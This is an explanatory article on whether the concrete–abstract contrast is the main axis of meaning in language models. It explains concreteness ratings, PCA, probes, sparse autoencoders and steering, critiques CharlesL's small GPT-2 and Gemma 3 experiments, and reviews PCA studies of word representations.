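# Is abstract versus concrete the main axis of meaning in language models?

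## What do "concreteness", "embedding" and "dominant axis" mean?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It takes in each word or piece of a word (a token) as a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A vector of 300 numbers marks a point in a space of 300 dimensions. Directions in that space sometimes correspond to a concept people recognise. In the best-known example, gender, the step from the vector for *man* to the vector for *woman* is roughly the same as the step from *king* to *queen*.

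Several analyses report another such direction, with concrete words such as *limestone* towards one end and abstract words such as *justice* towards the other. Whether it is the main axis of meaning in these models depends on how one measures concreteness, which of a model's many vectors one examines, and what "main" or "dominant" means.

### Concreteness as a rating

Psychologists measure concreteness by asking people to rate words. The standard source for English, *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014), reports ratings for 37,058 words and 2,896 two-word expressions. More than 4,000 people living in the United States rated them through a website for small paid tasks, and most items received at least 25 ratings. Raters scored each item from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) or marked it as unknown, and the final list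 includes only items that at least 85% of raters knew.

The instructions tied concreteness to experience. A person can explain *couch* by pointing at one, *sweet* by handing over some sugar and *jump* by jumping, so these words are concrete. Nobody can demonstrate *justice* this way, so explaining it takes other words. Each word's published score is the average of its ratings. *Equality* scored 1.41, *religion* 1.71, *atom* 3.34 and *grate* 4.82.

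Some scores look odd. *Dozen* scores 4.66. *Loving* scores 1.73 and *sailing* 4.17, although far more people have presumably experienced loving, as Brysbaert and colleagues remark. *Deafening* scores 1.41, the same as *equality*. Raters had instructions to consider all the senses and their own actions, yet the scores rise with how strongly people see or touch a thing and fall slightly with how strongly they hear it. The scale therefore measures something closer to "can be seen or handled" than to "can be perceived". Some psychologists doubt that concreteness is a single property.

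A word can average 3 because every rater answered 3, or because half answered 1 and half answered 5. Pollock (2017), in *Statistical and methodological problems with concreteness and other semantic variables*, compared the averages with the spread of the answers and found that raters disagree about nearly all mid-scale words. For *deed*, one rater may think of a property document and another of a heroic act. Researchers who want two clean groups of words therefore take them from the ends of the scale. For example, Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, counted nouns with scores of 4 or more as concrete and nouns with scores of 2 or less as abstract. They also report average scores of 3.52 for nouns, 2.92 for verbs and 2.49 for adjectives, so if a word list mixes the three, the contrast between its concrete and abstract words will partly be a contrast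 between parts of speech.

Each word is rated for concreteness on its own, so *window* has one score, even though it is concrete in "the window was broken" and much less so in "a window of opportunity". Some kinds of model vector have the same limitation.

### Where the vector comes from

Static embeddings, the oldest kind still in wide use, give each word one vector that stays the same in every sentence. Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are families of static embeddings. *Three Studies on Predicting Word Concreteness with Embedding Vectors* (Flor, 2024) compared fourteen sets of them, with 200 to 768 numbers per word, most often 300.

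Current language models are transformers, and they begin with a static embedding too, looked up in a table for each token. A stack of layers then works on it. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. All of them add their output to a running total. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) writes the result as a plain sum:

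Y = X₀ + (sum of all attention-head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs),

where X₀ is the input embedding and Y the model's final vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, or hidden state.

An activation changes with context, but in most language models only with the context to its left. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the sentences "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". Both begin with "The bar", so the vector at *bar* is the same in each and cannot distinguish the pub from the rod. Ghosh and Jiang instead add a question after the sentence, asking the model to rate the noun's concreteness from 1 to 5, and read the vector at the last token. This vector can reflect the whole sentence, but the question is likely to make concreteness more prominent in it.

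At its output end, the model has an unembedding matrix, which holds another fixed vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state and the token's unembedding vector, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of the next token y after the text x as proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of y.

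"The vector for *limestone*" can mean its entry in the input table, its hidden state at any of several dozen layers in any sentence, or its row in the unembedding matrix. A direction that stands out in one of these places need not stand out in another. Most of what happens in the residual stream has little to do directly with the next word. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that, on tightly constrained prompts, the part of the stream that the unembedding reads has fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands.

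*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the property and the data. One example is a model that had learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers used a linear method to read from its activations whether a piece was black or white, and got 62% to 75% right. Accuracy reached 99% when they kept the same model but redefined the property as whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

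### How principal component analysis finds an axis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most. It takes four steps.

1. Subtract the average vector from every vector, so that the cloud sits around zero. Otherwise the largest direction could simply be the one leading from zero to the middle of the cloud.
2. Form the covariance matrix S. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
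3. Find the eigenvectors of S. These are the directions a that S only stretches, so that Sa = λa for some number λ, the eigenvalue.
4. Divide the largest eigenvalue by the sum of all of them. The result is the explained variance of the first component.

The third step works because the variance of the data along a direction a of length 1 is aᵀSa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that maximising this quantity leads to the equation Sa = λa, and that the variance along a is then λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction of greatest spread. Each later component has the greatest spread among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones.

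As an example, four words have invented vectors of two numbers each: *limestone* (2, 1), *volcano* (2, −1), *justice* (−2, 1) and *censorship* (−2, −1). Both coordinates already average zero. The variance of the first is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4 and that of the second is 1. The products of the two coordinates are 2, −2, −2 and 2, which sum to zero, so the off-diagonal entries of S are zero. The eigenvectors are the two coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. The first principal component is the first coordinate axis, and it explains 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% of the variance.

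*Limestone* and *volcano* both score 2 on the first component, and *justice* and *censorship* both score −2. Readers supply the name "concreteness axis" themselves, since PCA returned only the direction (1, 0) and the number 4. It could equally have returned (−1, 0), which puts the abstract words on the positive side, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector. Naming a component may also be too easy. The second component has *limestone* and *justice* on one side and *volcano* and *censorship* on the other. Someone could label it "stability versus violence", and nothing in the calculation would support or contradict that label.

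Names for components are better justified in fields where each input is a known measurement. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. The first component, with 78.8% of the variance, gives all nine measurements weights of the same sign, so they call it overall size. The second, with 16.7%, contrasts lengths with heights and widths, so they call it shape. But the 217th number in a language model's hidden state has no meaning known in advance, so the analyst can only look at which words fall at the two ends of a component and propose a description. A different list of words may produce different ends.

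Whether a component's percentage of the variance is large also depends on the number of dimensions. An even split gives each component 50% in two dimensions but 0.13% in 768, so a first component with 2% of the variance in 768 dimensions would still have about fifteen times the average share.

Variance also depends on the units of measurement, and Jolliffe and Cadima warn that the components can change when the units of some variables do. A similar problem arises in language models if we multiply all the unembedding vectors by an invertible matrix and apply the matching inverse transformation to the hidden states. Every dot product stays the same, and so, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* notes, does every predicted probability. But the variances can change, so two sets of coordinates that describe exactly the same predictions can have different first components.

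### Methods that start from labels

PCA uses only the vectors. A researcher can instead sort the words by concreteness first, then look for the direction that matches that sorting.

The simplest way to find a concreteness direction is the difference of means, which is the average vector of the concrete words minus the average vector of the abstract words. In the four-word example, this gives (2, 0) − (−2, 0) = (4, 0). This vector lies along the same line as the first component, but the order of subtraction ensures that it points from abstract to concrete. The dot product of any new vector with this direction is its concreteness score.

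A probe is a small model that learns to predict the property from the vector. To tell two groups apart, it usually learns a weight for each coordinate, adds up the weighted coordinates and converts the sum into a probability. To predict a rating on a scale, it can be an ordinary regression, which is how Flor predicted the 1-to-5 ratings from static embeddings. The weights of such a linear probe also form a direction. This direction can differ from the difference of means because the weights are chosen to predict as well as possible, and they can include coordinates that only help to cancel noise.

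Like PCA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, but it learns many directions at once. An encoder turns each activation into a much longer list of feature values, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions, one per feature, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training penalises reconstruction error and the number of active features, so only a few of the many thousands are active for any one token. A person, or more often another language model, then names a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is active.

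Researchers use steering to test what a direction from any of these sources does. They add a multiple of the direction, αw, to the hidden state h while the model is running, then compare the output with what the model writes without steering.

A difference of means can be computed for any labeling of a word list, even a random one, so a concreteness direction found this way is evidence about the model only to the extent that it correctly sorts words that weren't used to compute it. PCA uses no labels, so its first component could represent anything. If that component does represent concreteness, this is evidence that concreteness accounts for much of the variation in those data.

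### Four meanings of "dominant"

A direction may be dominant in any of four senses. It may carry the most variance, which is what PCA ranks. It may separate two groups most clearly. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen concrete word scores higher than a randomly chosen abstract one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It may contribute most to the agreement between the model and people about which words are similar. Ghosh and Jiang cite work by Iaia and colleagues (2025) in which concreteness accounts for a substantial part of that agreement. Finally, it may have the strongest causal effect, so that moving a hidden state along it changes the output more than moving it the same distance along any other direction.

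A small change to the four-word example shows how these can differ. Multiplying each word's second coordinate by five gives *limestone* (2, 5), *volcano* (2, −5), *justice* (−2, 5) and *censorship* (−2, −5). Suppose people find *limestone* more like *volcano* than like *justice*. Suppose also that these vectors are final hidden states and that the first number in every unembedding vector is zero, so the first coordinate never affects a token's score.

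| Sense of "dominant" | Horizontal axis (concrete–abstract) | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 14% | 86% |
| AUROC for concrete against abstract | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Similarity along this axis alone agrees with people | Yes | No |
| Effect on output scores of a move along it | None | All of it |

The horizontal axis ranks above the vertical axis in the second and third rows and below it in the first and fourth. PCA would now put the vertical axis first, so an analyst who looked only at the first component would wrongly conclude that these vectors do not distinguish concrete words from abstract ones.

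Real models show similar but less extreme gaps. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. It measured how well each method's direction detects a concept in a text (AUROC) and how well it steers the model towards the concept, as graded from 0 to 2 by another language model. Difference of means and linear probes detected concepts equally well, at 0.942 and 0.940, but difference of means steered better, at 0.239 against 0.098. The first principal component detected far worse, at 0.652, yet steered about as well as the probe, at 0.105. Wu and colleagues computed that component only from texts containing the concept, which seems to put PCA at a disadvantage, but including the other texts made no significant difference. All three methods steered weakly compared with asking the model in the prompt to include the concept,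 which scored 0.894.

Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in that comparison, scoring 0.695 for detection and 0.165 for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen have since shown that much of the steering shortfall came from the choice of features. When they used labelled texts to pick the features and set the steering strength separately for each, the scores came close to those of LoRA, a light form of retraining, but stayed below those of prompting. Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, but they may need labelled texts before their directions are of much use.

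Lee and colleagues distinguish in theory between the claim that a linear method can read a property from a representation and the claim that the model uses the property when it produces its output. Only an intervention can support the second claim. Ghosh and Jiang tested both claims for concreteness in four models. A single direction separated literal from figurative uses of the same nouns with an AUROC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onward. Steering along it towards the abstract end turned only 9 to 15 of 100 literal sentences into figurative ones. With steering towards the concrete end, 67 to 75 of 100 figurative sentences came out literal, compared with 39 to 52 without steering. Part of this asymmetry comes from the task, since writing a good metaphor is harder than removing one. The direction clearly has some effect on what these models write, but calling it dominant in the causal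 sense would require running the same test on many other directions and finding them weaker.

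## What did small experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma 3 show?

On 19 February 2026, an independent researcher writing as CharlesL published the first of three posts on LessWrong, a forum where much informal AI safety research appears. CharlesL argues in the posts that small language models have an "abstract/concrete axis". The experiments use 20 prompts or words at a time, and CharlesL describes the work as early-stage.

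### A search for controversy in GPT-2

The experiment in CharlesL's first post was designed to study political controversy, not concreteness. Chatbots tend to hedge on politically controversial topics, and CharlesL wanted to know whether a model already represents such topics differently before anyone trains it on human feedback. The test used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that never had that training, and 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". Five were politically controversial, five morally controversial, five neutral and abstract, and five neutral and concrete.

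CharlesL found nothing of interest in the most probable next tokens. CharlesL then computed the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts, which is the dot product of their vectors after scaling each to length 1. All the similarities were high because every prompt ends in the same word and the vectors came from that position, so they had a large part in common. Subtracting the average vector removes this part. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

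After this subtraction, the prompts did show some grouping at GPT-2's last layer. Abstract and social topics seemed to resemble one another, and so did concrete, physical ones. CharlesL called this division the "primary axis". The prompts did not group by controversy.

The post reports no PCA, so "primary" is based on how a table of similarities looks, not on a measured share of variance. Subtracting the mean produces part of that look, because the centred vectors add up to zero. If all 20 have length 1, the squared length of their sum is 20 + 380c, where c is the average similarity between two different prompts. Setting this to zero gives c = −1/19, or about −0.05. Any cluster of similar prompts must therefore be offset by pairs with negative similarity, which makes the table seem to have two sides. The subtraction does not determine which prompts land on which side, so the grouping by topic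 still needs an explanation.

The five concrete prompts might stand apart because they are about physical things, because they are not about society, or because of some accident of the particular words. CharlesL designed only one group to be concrete, and two of the other three groups consist of social controversies. CharlesL acknowledges that the groups are small and that most prompts were three to five tokens long, which could itself affect the vectors. The prompt format may matter too. CharlesL thinks "[Thing] is" resembles the start of an encyclopaedia article more than a political comment on Reddit, so GPT-2 may not have needed to represent controversy at that point. The predicted next tokens were much the same across the groups, even though the vectors differed.

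### Shared features in Gemma 3 270M

In the second post, CharlesL moved to Gemma 3 270M, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models. According to neuralblog's *Gemma 3 270M's Digit Embeddings* (2025), 170 million of its 270 million parameters are embedding vectors, which leaves 100 million for the layers that process context. CharlesL also replaced raw hidden states with sparse autoencoder features, because these have readable descriptions that could show what each side of the axis consists of. The release described in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* includes ready-made autoencoders for every layer of the model. Each autoencoder used in the post has about 16,000 features, of which typically 10 to 150 are active at any one token, depending on the version.

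Jaccard overlap measures the separation between concrete and abstract prompts. It is the number of features active for both kinds of prompt, divided by the number active for at least one. For example, the concrete prompts might activate features for rocks, chemistry, colour and the verb *is*, while the abstract prompts activate features for law, debate and the verb *is*. They share one feature out of six, so the overlap is 1/6, or about 0.17. Overlap ranges from 0, when no features are shared, to 1, when all are, so a lower number means more separation.

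With ten prompts each, the abstract and concrete sides shared nearly half their features at layer 5 and were mostly separate by layer 9. At layer 15 their overlap was 0.102. CharlesL concludes that the model constructs the distinction as it processes the text. But any two topics would separate with depth in this way, because the features again came from the last token, which was *is* in both of the post's example prompts. In early layers that token's vector mostly reflects the word *is*, and attention brings in the topic later.

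CharlesL ran the same comparison on four other contrasts to see whether abstract/concrete was special. Positive/negative and animate/inanimate had overlaps of 0.28 to 0.29, and formal/informal separated much more clearly than those two. Social/nonsocial had an overlap of 0.083, lower than abstract/concrete. CharlesL calls abstract/concrete "a privileged axis, but not the only one", but by this measure social/nonsocial separates slightly more clearly. This also matters for the GPT-2 result, where "abstract" and "social" fell on the same side.

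The wording of the prompts is a bigger problem. A typical abstract prompt was "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is", and a typical concrete one was "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is". These differ in the words around the topic as well as in the topic itself. The features that CharlesL lists as typical of the abstract side include one for qualification and one for problems, and those for the concrete side include one for composition and one for geology. "Nuance" and "debate" could activate the qualification and problem features whatever the topic, and "molecules that makes up" could activate the composition feature, so only the geology feature is clearly tied to the topic of limestone.

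*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 9B and finds that the specialist features in both respond more to syntax than to meaning, although the representation as a whole clusters by meaning. This gives reason to expect that two sets of prompts with different sentence patterns would activate different specialist features even if their topics matched.

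The post also reports almost no overlap between the features that separate abstract from concrete and those that separate formal from informal, and presents this as evidence that the two dimensions are independent. But the two contrasts used different prompts, which is enough to produce different features. Separate features can also have overlapping effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), most features responded to only one concept, yet steering one of them often changed several.

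CharlesL found clusters of abstract and concrete features, but no single feature for either. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, may have one for "abstract". Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues model features, describes one of that model's features as active on abstract nouns but not on concrete objects or people. A language model wrote that description, so it still needs to be tested.

### Other prompts, bare words and Wikipedia sentences

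A reader of the second post suggested trying other phrasings such as "describe x:", giving the model the word alone, and taking sentences from existing text. CharlesL reports all three checks in the third post and thanks Nathan Helm-Burger for suggesting the line of research.

The new tests use the same model, layer and 20 topics. The concrete topics include *limestone*, *volcano* and *blood*, and the abstract ones include *censorship*, *privacy* and *immigration policy*. Each topic appears in five frames. One is the original template for concrete or abstract topics, and the other four are the same for all topics: "Limestone is", "Describe limestone:", "Tell me about limestone" and "The concept of limestone".

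| Prompts | Position of the vector | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate templates, second post | Last token | 0.102 |
| Separate templates, third post | Last token | 0.059 |
| Four shared frames | Last token | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Word or phrase alone | Last token | 0.154 |
| About 280 Wikipedia sentences | The target word | 0.325 |

The average over all five frames is 0.169. Without the original templates, it is about 0.20, more than three times the 0.059 that those templates gave. CharlesL concludes that the original prompts amplified the separation without creating it, which fits these numbers. The abstract side also had only 90 active features with its own template, compared with 244 to 288 in the shared frames. Ten prompts with nearly the same wording activate many of the same features, which keeps each side's list short. Using different wording for the two sides also means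 their lists share fewer features.

The separate templates gave 0.102 in one post and 0.059 in the next. The wording in the examples changed slightly, from "molecules that makes up" to "components of", but the posts do not explain the difference between the two results. This difference is more than twice the gap between abstract/concrete and social/nonsocial, so that gap is weak evidence of which of the two separates better.

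Words on their own gave 0.154, so the two sides still separate without a surrounding sentence, but largely through different features than in the full prompts. CharlesL scored how strongly each feature favoured one side, once for the bare words and once for the full prompts. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.211, which means they share about 4% of their variation. The correlation was higher for topics made of several tokens, such as *limestone* and *bioethics* (0.384), than for single-token words (0.080). CharlesL suspects that ambiguity is responsible, because the single-token words include *justice*, *bridge* and *trunk*. A *trunk* may belong to a tree, an elephant or a car, and a bare word gives no context to show which is meant.

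The Wikipedia result is the hardest to interpret. CharlesL takes the overlap of 0.325 as a noisier version of the same separation because it is "still well below 0.5", but 0.5 has no special meaning on this scale. In the second post, an overlap of 0.28 to 0.29 counted as the mark of a weak axis, and 0.325 is higher. But those figures came from ten prompts a side, and this one came from about 280 sentences. More sentences activate more features on each side, including more that the sides share, so the overlap can rise without any change in how the model represents the words. The resampled confidence interval, 0.264 to 0.315, doesn't contain the estimate because, as the post explains, resampling repeats some sentences and drops others, which reduces their variety.

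### Why do concrete words have steadier features?

In the third post, CharlesL found 57 robust concrete features and 18 robust abstract ones. A feature counts as biased if its mean activation is at least 50 on either the concrete or the abstract side and twice as high there as on the other, and as robust if it is biased in at least four of the five frames. Of the robust concrete features, 33 were biased in all five frames, compared with 4 of the abstract ones.

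Some of these features have nothing to do with concreteness. When CharlesL looked up the robust features on Neuronpedia, about 70% of the concrete ones had descriptions from the physical world, such as mineralogy, astronomy, woodwork and blood. The rest seemed to result from the particular words chosen for the list. One, for example, is active on the letter *m*, which several of the concrete words contain. The abstract list was similarly mixed. It included features for comparison and problems, but also for AI and gender, which look more like topics than abstractness. Removing the estimated 30% of artefacts leaves about 40 concrete and 12 or 13 abstract features, still a ratio of roughly three to one.

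CharlesL suggests that physical objects have fairly fixed properties, while abstract ideas depend on their relations to other things, so representing them takes more context. A simpler possible explanation for the counts is the choice of words. *Immigration policy*, *governance*, *censorship* and *inequality* all belong to politics and can share a handful of features, while *blood*, *volcano* and *atmosphere* come from different fields and can each have their own.

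A feature can qualify by activating on only one word. The mean is taken over ten words, so an activation of 500 on *blood* and 0 on the other nine gives a mean of 50. The robust feature for blood may have got onto the list this way, in which case it is evidence only about how the model represents blood, not about concreteness. Counting how many of the ten words activate each feature would settle this.

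Of the robust concrete features, 58% held in all five frames, compared with 22% of the abstract ones. This difference fits the author's account better than an explanation based on variety in the word list, although the 22% comes from only 18 features.

All 75 robust features were also active in the Wikipedia sentences, which CharlesL considers the strongest result of the three checks. But the test was easy to pass, because a feature counted as active at any value above zero and had about 280 sentences in which to reach one. The post does not show that each feature still favoured the same side, as its author acknowledges.

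### How low is a low overlap?

Whether an overlap of 0.102 is low depends on what overlap one would expect without a concreteness axis. Suppose 20 prompts each activate the same 10 grammatical features, plus 20 features that no other prompt activates, and none of these features represents concreteness. Any split of the prompts into two groups of ten gives 10 shared features out of 10 + (20 × 20) = 410, an overlap of 0.024, which is lower than any value in the three posts.

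A shuffled-label baseline would detect this. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 prompts into two groups of ten. A researcher would compute the overlap for a few thousand random divisions and count how many are as low as or lower than the real one. In the imaginary model, every division gives 0.024, so the real labels would not stand out. If the real division gave a lower overlap than 99% of the random ones, the labels would reflect something that the concrete words share and the abstract words lack.

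The shuffling would have to stay within a single shared frame, such as "Limestone is". With the original templates, only the true division keeps the two kinds of wording apart, so it would stand out even if the topics made no difference. A positive result within one frame could still reflect the difference between geology and politics rather than between concrete and abstract. To rule that out, one could test whether the features of concrete words from other fields, such as furniture and animals, overlap more with those of the old concrete list than with those of the abstract one.

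Picking features at random is a much weaker baseline. Two random sets of 90 features out of about 16,000 would share half a feature on average, for an overlap of about 0.003. Even the sides with separate templates overlap far more than that. However, the way Google DeepMind trained the autoencoders reduces the overlap. The training included a penalty that prevents features from being active too often, and both sides would have shared the features that are active on most texts.

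*One Language, Two Scripts* offers a better-controlled comparison of feature overlap. It uses Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet, to change a sentence's tokens completely while keeping its meaning. In Gemma models, the same sentence in the two scripts activated highly overlapping features, far above random baselines. Rewording a sentence within one script changed the features more than switching scripts did. This supports the idea that features track meaning, but it also shows that a change of phrasing, like the one between the two original templates, can substantially change which features activate. The agreement between scripts grew with model size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so the features of the smallest model, which CharlesL's second and third posts use, depend most on how a text is written.

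Even a convincingly low overlap would not show that concreteness accounts for much of the variance in hidden states. An autoencoder rebuilds each hidden state as a weighted sum of feature directions, so the variance depends on how much the features' values change from prompt to prompt and on where the directions point. Jaccard overlap depends only on which features have values above zero.

The overlap in active features therefore doesn't show whether the direction with the most variance separates abstract from concrete prompts. Suppose both kinds of prompt activate the same ten features, but one feature has a value of 100 on every concrete prompt and 1 on every abstract prompt, while the others barely vary. The overlap is 1, which looks like no separation, yet nearly all the variance lies along the line between abstract and concrete. Now suppose the two kinds share only one feature, which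 varies between 0 and 500 for reasons unrelated to concreteness, and each kind also has 20 weakly active features of its own. The overlap is 1/41, or 0.024, but the direction with the most variance is unrelated to concreteness.

A feature on the abstract list may point in almost the same direction as one on the concrete list. Each hidden state in Gemma 3 270M has only 640 dimensions, so the 16,000 feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

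CharlesL does not claim a causal result and notes that the tests were limited to ten words per category, one model and one size of autoencoder. One planned next step is to switch off the robust features and see whether the model's predictions change. CharlesL also plans to repeat the tests on the Pythia models, whose saved training stages could show when the separation appears, and to use larger word lists balanced for length, frequency and first letter. Measuring variance would require a PCA of the vectors themselves.

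## Is concreteness the first principal component of word representations?

Several groups have run PCA on word representations and named the components. Concreteness was the first component in only one kind of model, a version of the language model BERT with extra training on captioned photographs. It was the second component in ordinary word2vec embeddings. In two studies of large language models, the first component was good versus bad, but those studies used hand-picked scales, which may not have included concreteness.

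### Osgood's three dimensions

Psychologists were naming such components before language models existed. In the 1950s, Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between two opposite adjectives, such as soft and hard or clean and dirty, a method called the semantic differential. In one of the founding studies, described in *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026), 100 undergraduates rated 20 nouns on 50 scales. The researchers then used factor analysis, a family of methods closely related to PCA, to reduce the 50 scales to a few combinations. Across many such studies, they found the same three, in descending order of variance explained: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later psychologists mostly use the terms valence, dominance and arousal.

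Hollis and Westbury (2016) recount in *The principals of meaning* that the three dimensions also appeared when people rated paintings, sculptures and sonar signals. Osgood found other factors, but they were usually harder to interpret. The three dimensions could also merge, as when people who called a political idea good tended to call it strong and active too. A separate map of English words, in *Principal Semantic Components of Language and the Measurement of Meaning*, has good/bad as its first component and calm/exciting as its second. On that map, *serenity* is fairly good and very calm.

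Concreteness is not one of Osgood's three dimensions, but PCA on ratings can only combine the scales that people rated, and the number of similar scales affects which component comes first. Suppose people rate words on eleven scales, each with a variance of 1. Ten are variants of good versus bad, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, and any two of them correlate at 0.5. The eleventh is concrete–abstract and correlates with none of the others. The first component weights the ten similar scales equally and has a variance of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, half the total of 11. Concreteness comes second, with 1/11 of the total variance, or 9%.

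We can now replace six of the good–bad scales with variants of concrete–abstract, such as touchable–untouchable, that again correlate at 0.5 with one another. Concreteness then has seven scales and a variance of 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4, while good–bad has four scales and a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Concreteness becomes the first component, with 36% of the total variance, although neither the words nor anyone's opinion of them has changed.

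Dodds and colleagues' re-analysis is the clearest example of this limit. They took more than 20,000 English words and phrases scored for valence, arousal and dominance, and found that the three overlap, with valence and dominance correlating at about 0.49. They propose power, danger and structure as better dimensions. Because the analysis uses only three scores, it can yield at most three components, all of them mixtures of valence, arousal and dominance.

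### Osgood's method inside language models

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) applied the semantic differential to the input embedding tables of three Gemma 3 models (1, 12 and 27 billion parameters). For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, normalized the differences to the same length and averaged them. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and this average direction. They scored 301 words on 28 scales, and the scores correlated with people's ratings of the same words at 0.3 to 0.7.

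PCA on this table of scores gave three components that together explain 40% to 55% of the variance. If the 28 scales were unrelated, three components would explain about 11%. Good–bad had the largest weight in the first component at all three model sizes. The second component runs from *plain* and *slow* to *spicy* and *fiery*, which Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy", and the third roughly matches Osgood's activity. Kozlowski and colleagues dropped twelve of the original survey's 40 scales, some because they were too similar to others. This reduces the double counting in the example above, but the researchers still chose which scales to include.

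In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) used hidden states instead of the embedding table, taking them from layer 8 of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and layer 40 of a 70-billion-parameter one. They put each of 360 words into four prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the hidden states over all tokens and all four prompts. They again built each axis from ten antonym pairs, this time for 32 scales. A survey of 1,750 people provided the human ratings, about 24 for each word on each scale.

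They then ran PCA on the human ratings, on the scores of the 360 words on the model's 32 axes, and on the 32 axis vectors alone. The first three components explain more than half the variance in the human ratings and more than 70% in the word scores. The axis vectors were the hardest test. If they were all at right angles and equally long, three components would explain about 9% of the variance. The first three actually explain more than 45% in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger.

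Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the model's three dimensions with the human ones using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of dimensions, one from each set, that agree best, then the next best pair, and so on. Three correlations of 1 would mean that the two sets span the same space. They describe all three correlations as high. By comparison, two unrelated three-dimensional spaces compared over 32 axes would give squared correlations averaging about 0.1. The individual components match less well. The first is evaluation in both people and models, but the second and third do not line up well until the analysis rotates them.

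The 32 scales may not include concrete–abstract, which is not among those that Kozlowski and Boutyline name in the text. They used all but four of the survey's 36 scales. Twenty of the 36 date from a 1958 study that chose them to "exhaust the semantic space most thoroughly", and the sixteen newer ones cover social attributes such as free–unfree. If concrete–abstract is missing, a concreteness direction could appear only where it overlaps with the other scales, because every component is a weighted sum of the axis vectors.

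Such overlap is unlikely because of how the two studies build their axes. *Kind* and *cruel* are about equally abstract, as are *beautiful* and *ugly*, so subtracting one word's vector from its opposite's removes whatever the two share because they are abstract. The studies therefore give good evidence that evaluation outranks other scales of this type in language models, but hardly any about how it compares with concreteness.

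### PCA on the word vectors themselves

Running PCA directly on word vectors avoids the need to choose scales. Hollis and Westbury did this with word2vec embeddings, which represent each word as 300 numbers. Google had trained them on news text using the skip-gram method, in which a network learns to predict the words around a given word. Hollis and Westbury kept 12,344 words with published ratings for concreteness, valence, arousal, dominance and age of acquisition (the age at which people learn a word). They also had each word's frequency, its length and the number of words with similar spelling.

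Concreteness correlated reliably with 238 of the 300 coordinates of the original vectors, but no single coordinate stood out, and the strongest correlation was 0.39. PCA concentrated concreteness in fewer dimensions, with only 23 components correlating reliably with it. The table shows the absolute correlations for the first eight components, since the sign of a component is arbitrary.

| Component | Frequency | Concreteness | Age of acquisition | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
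|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
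| Sum of squares | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Hollis and Westbury named a component after a variable only if the two correlated more strongly with each other than with anything else in the analysis. By this rule, the first component is word frequency, the second concreteness, the fifth valence and the seventh dominance. The fourth correlates about equally with age of acquisition and word length (0.35), so they multiplied the two and called the result specificity of meaning. The third, sixth and eighth have no label, though the words at one end of the sixth include *mango*, *herbs* and *honey*, which suggests edibility.

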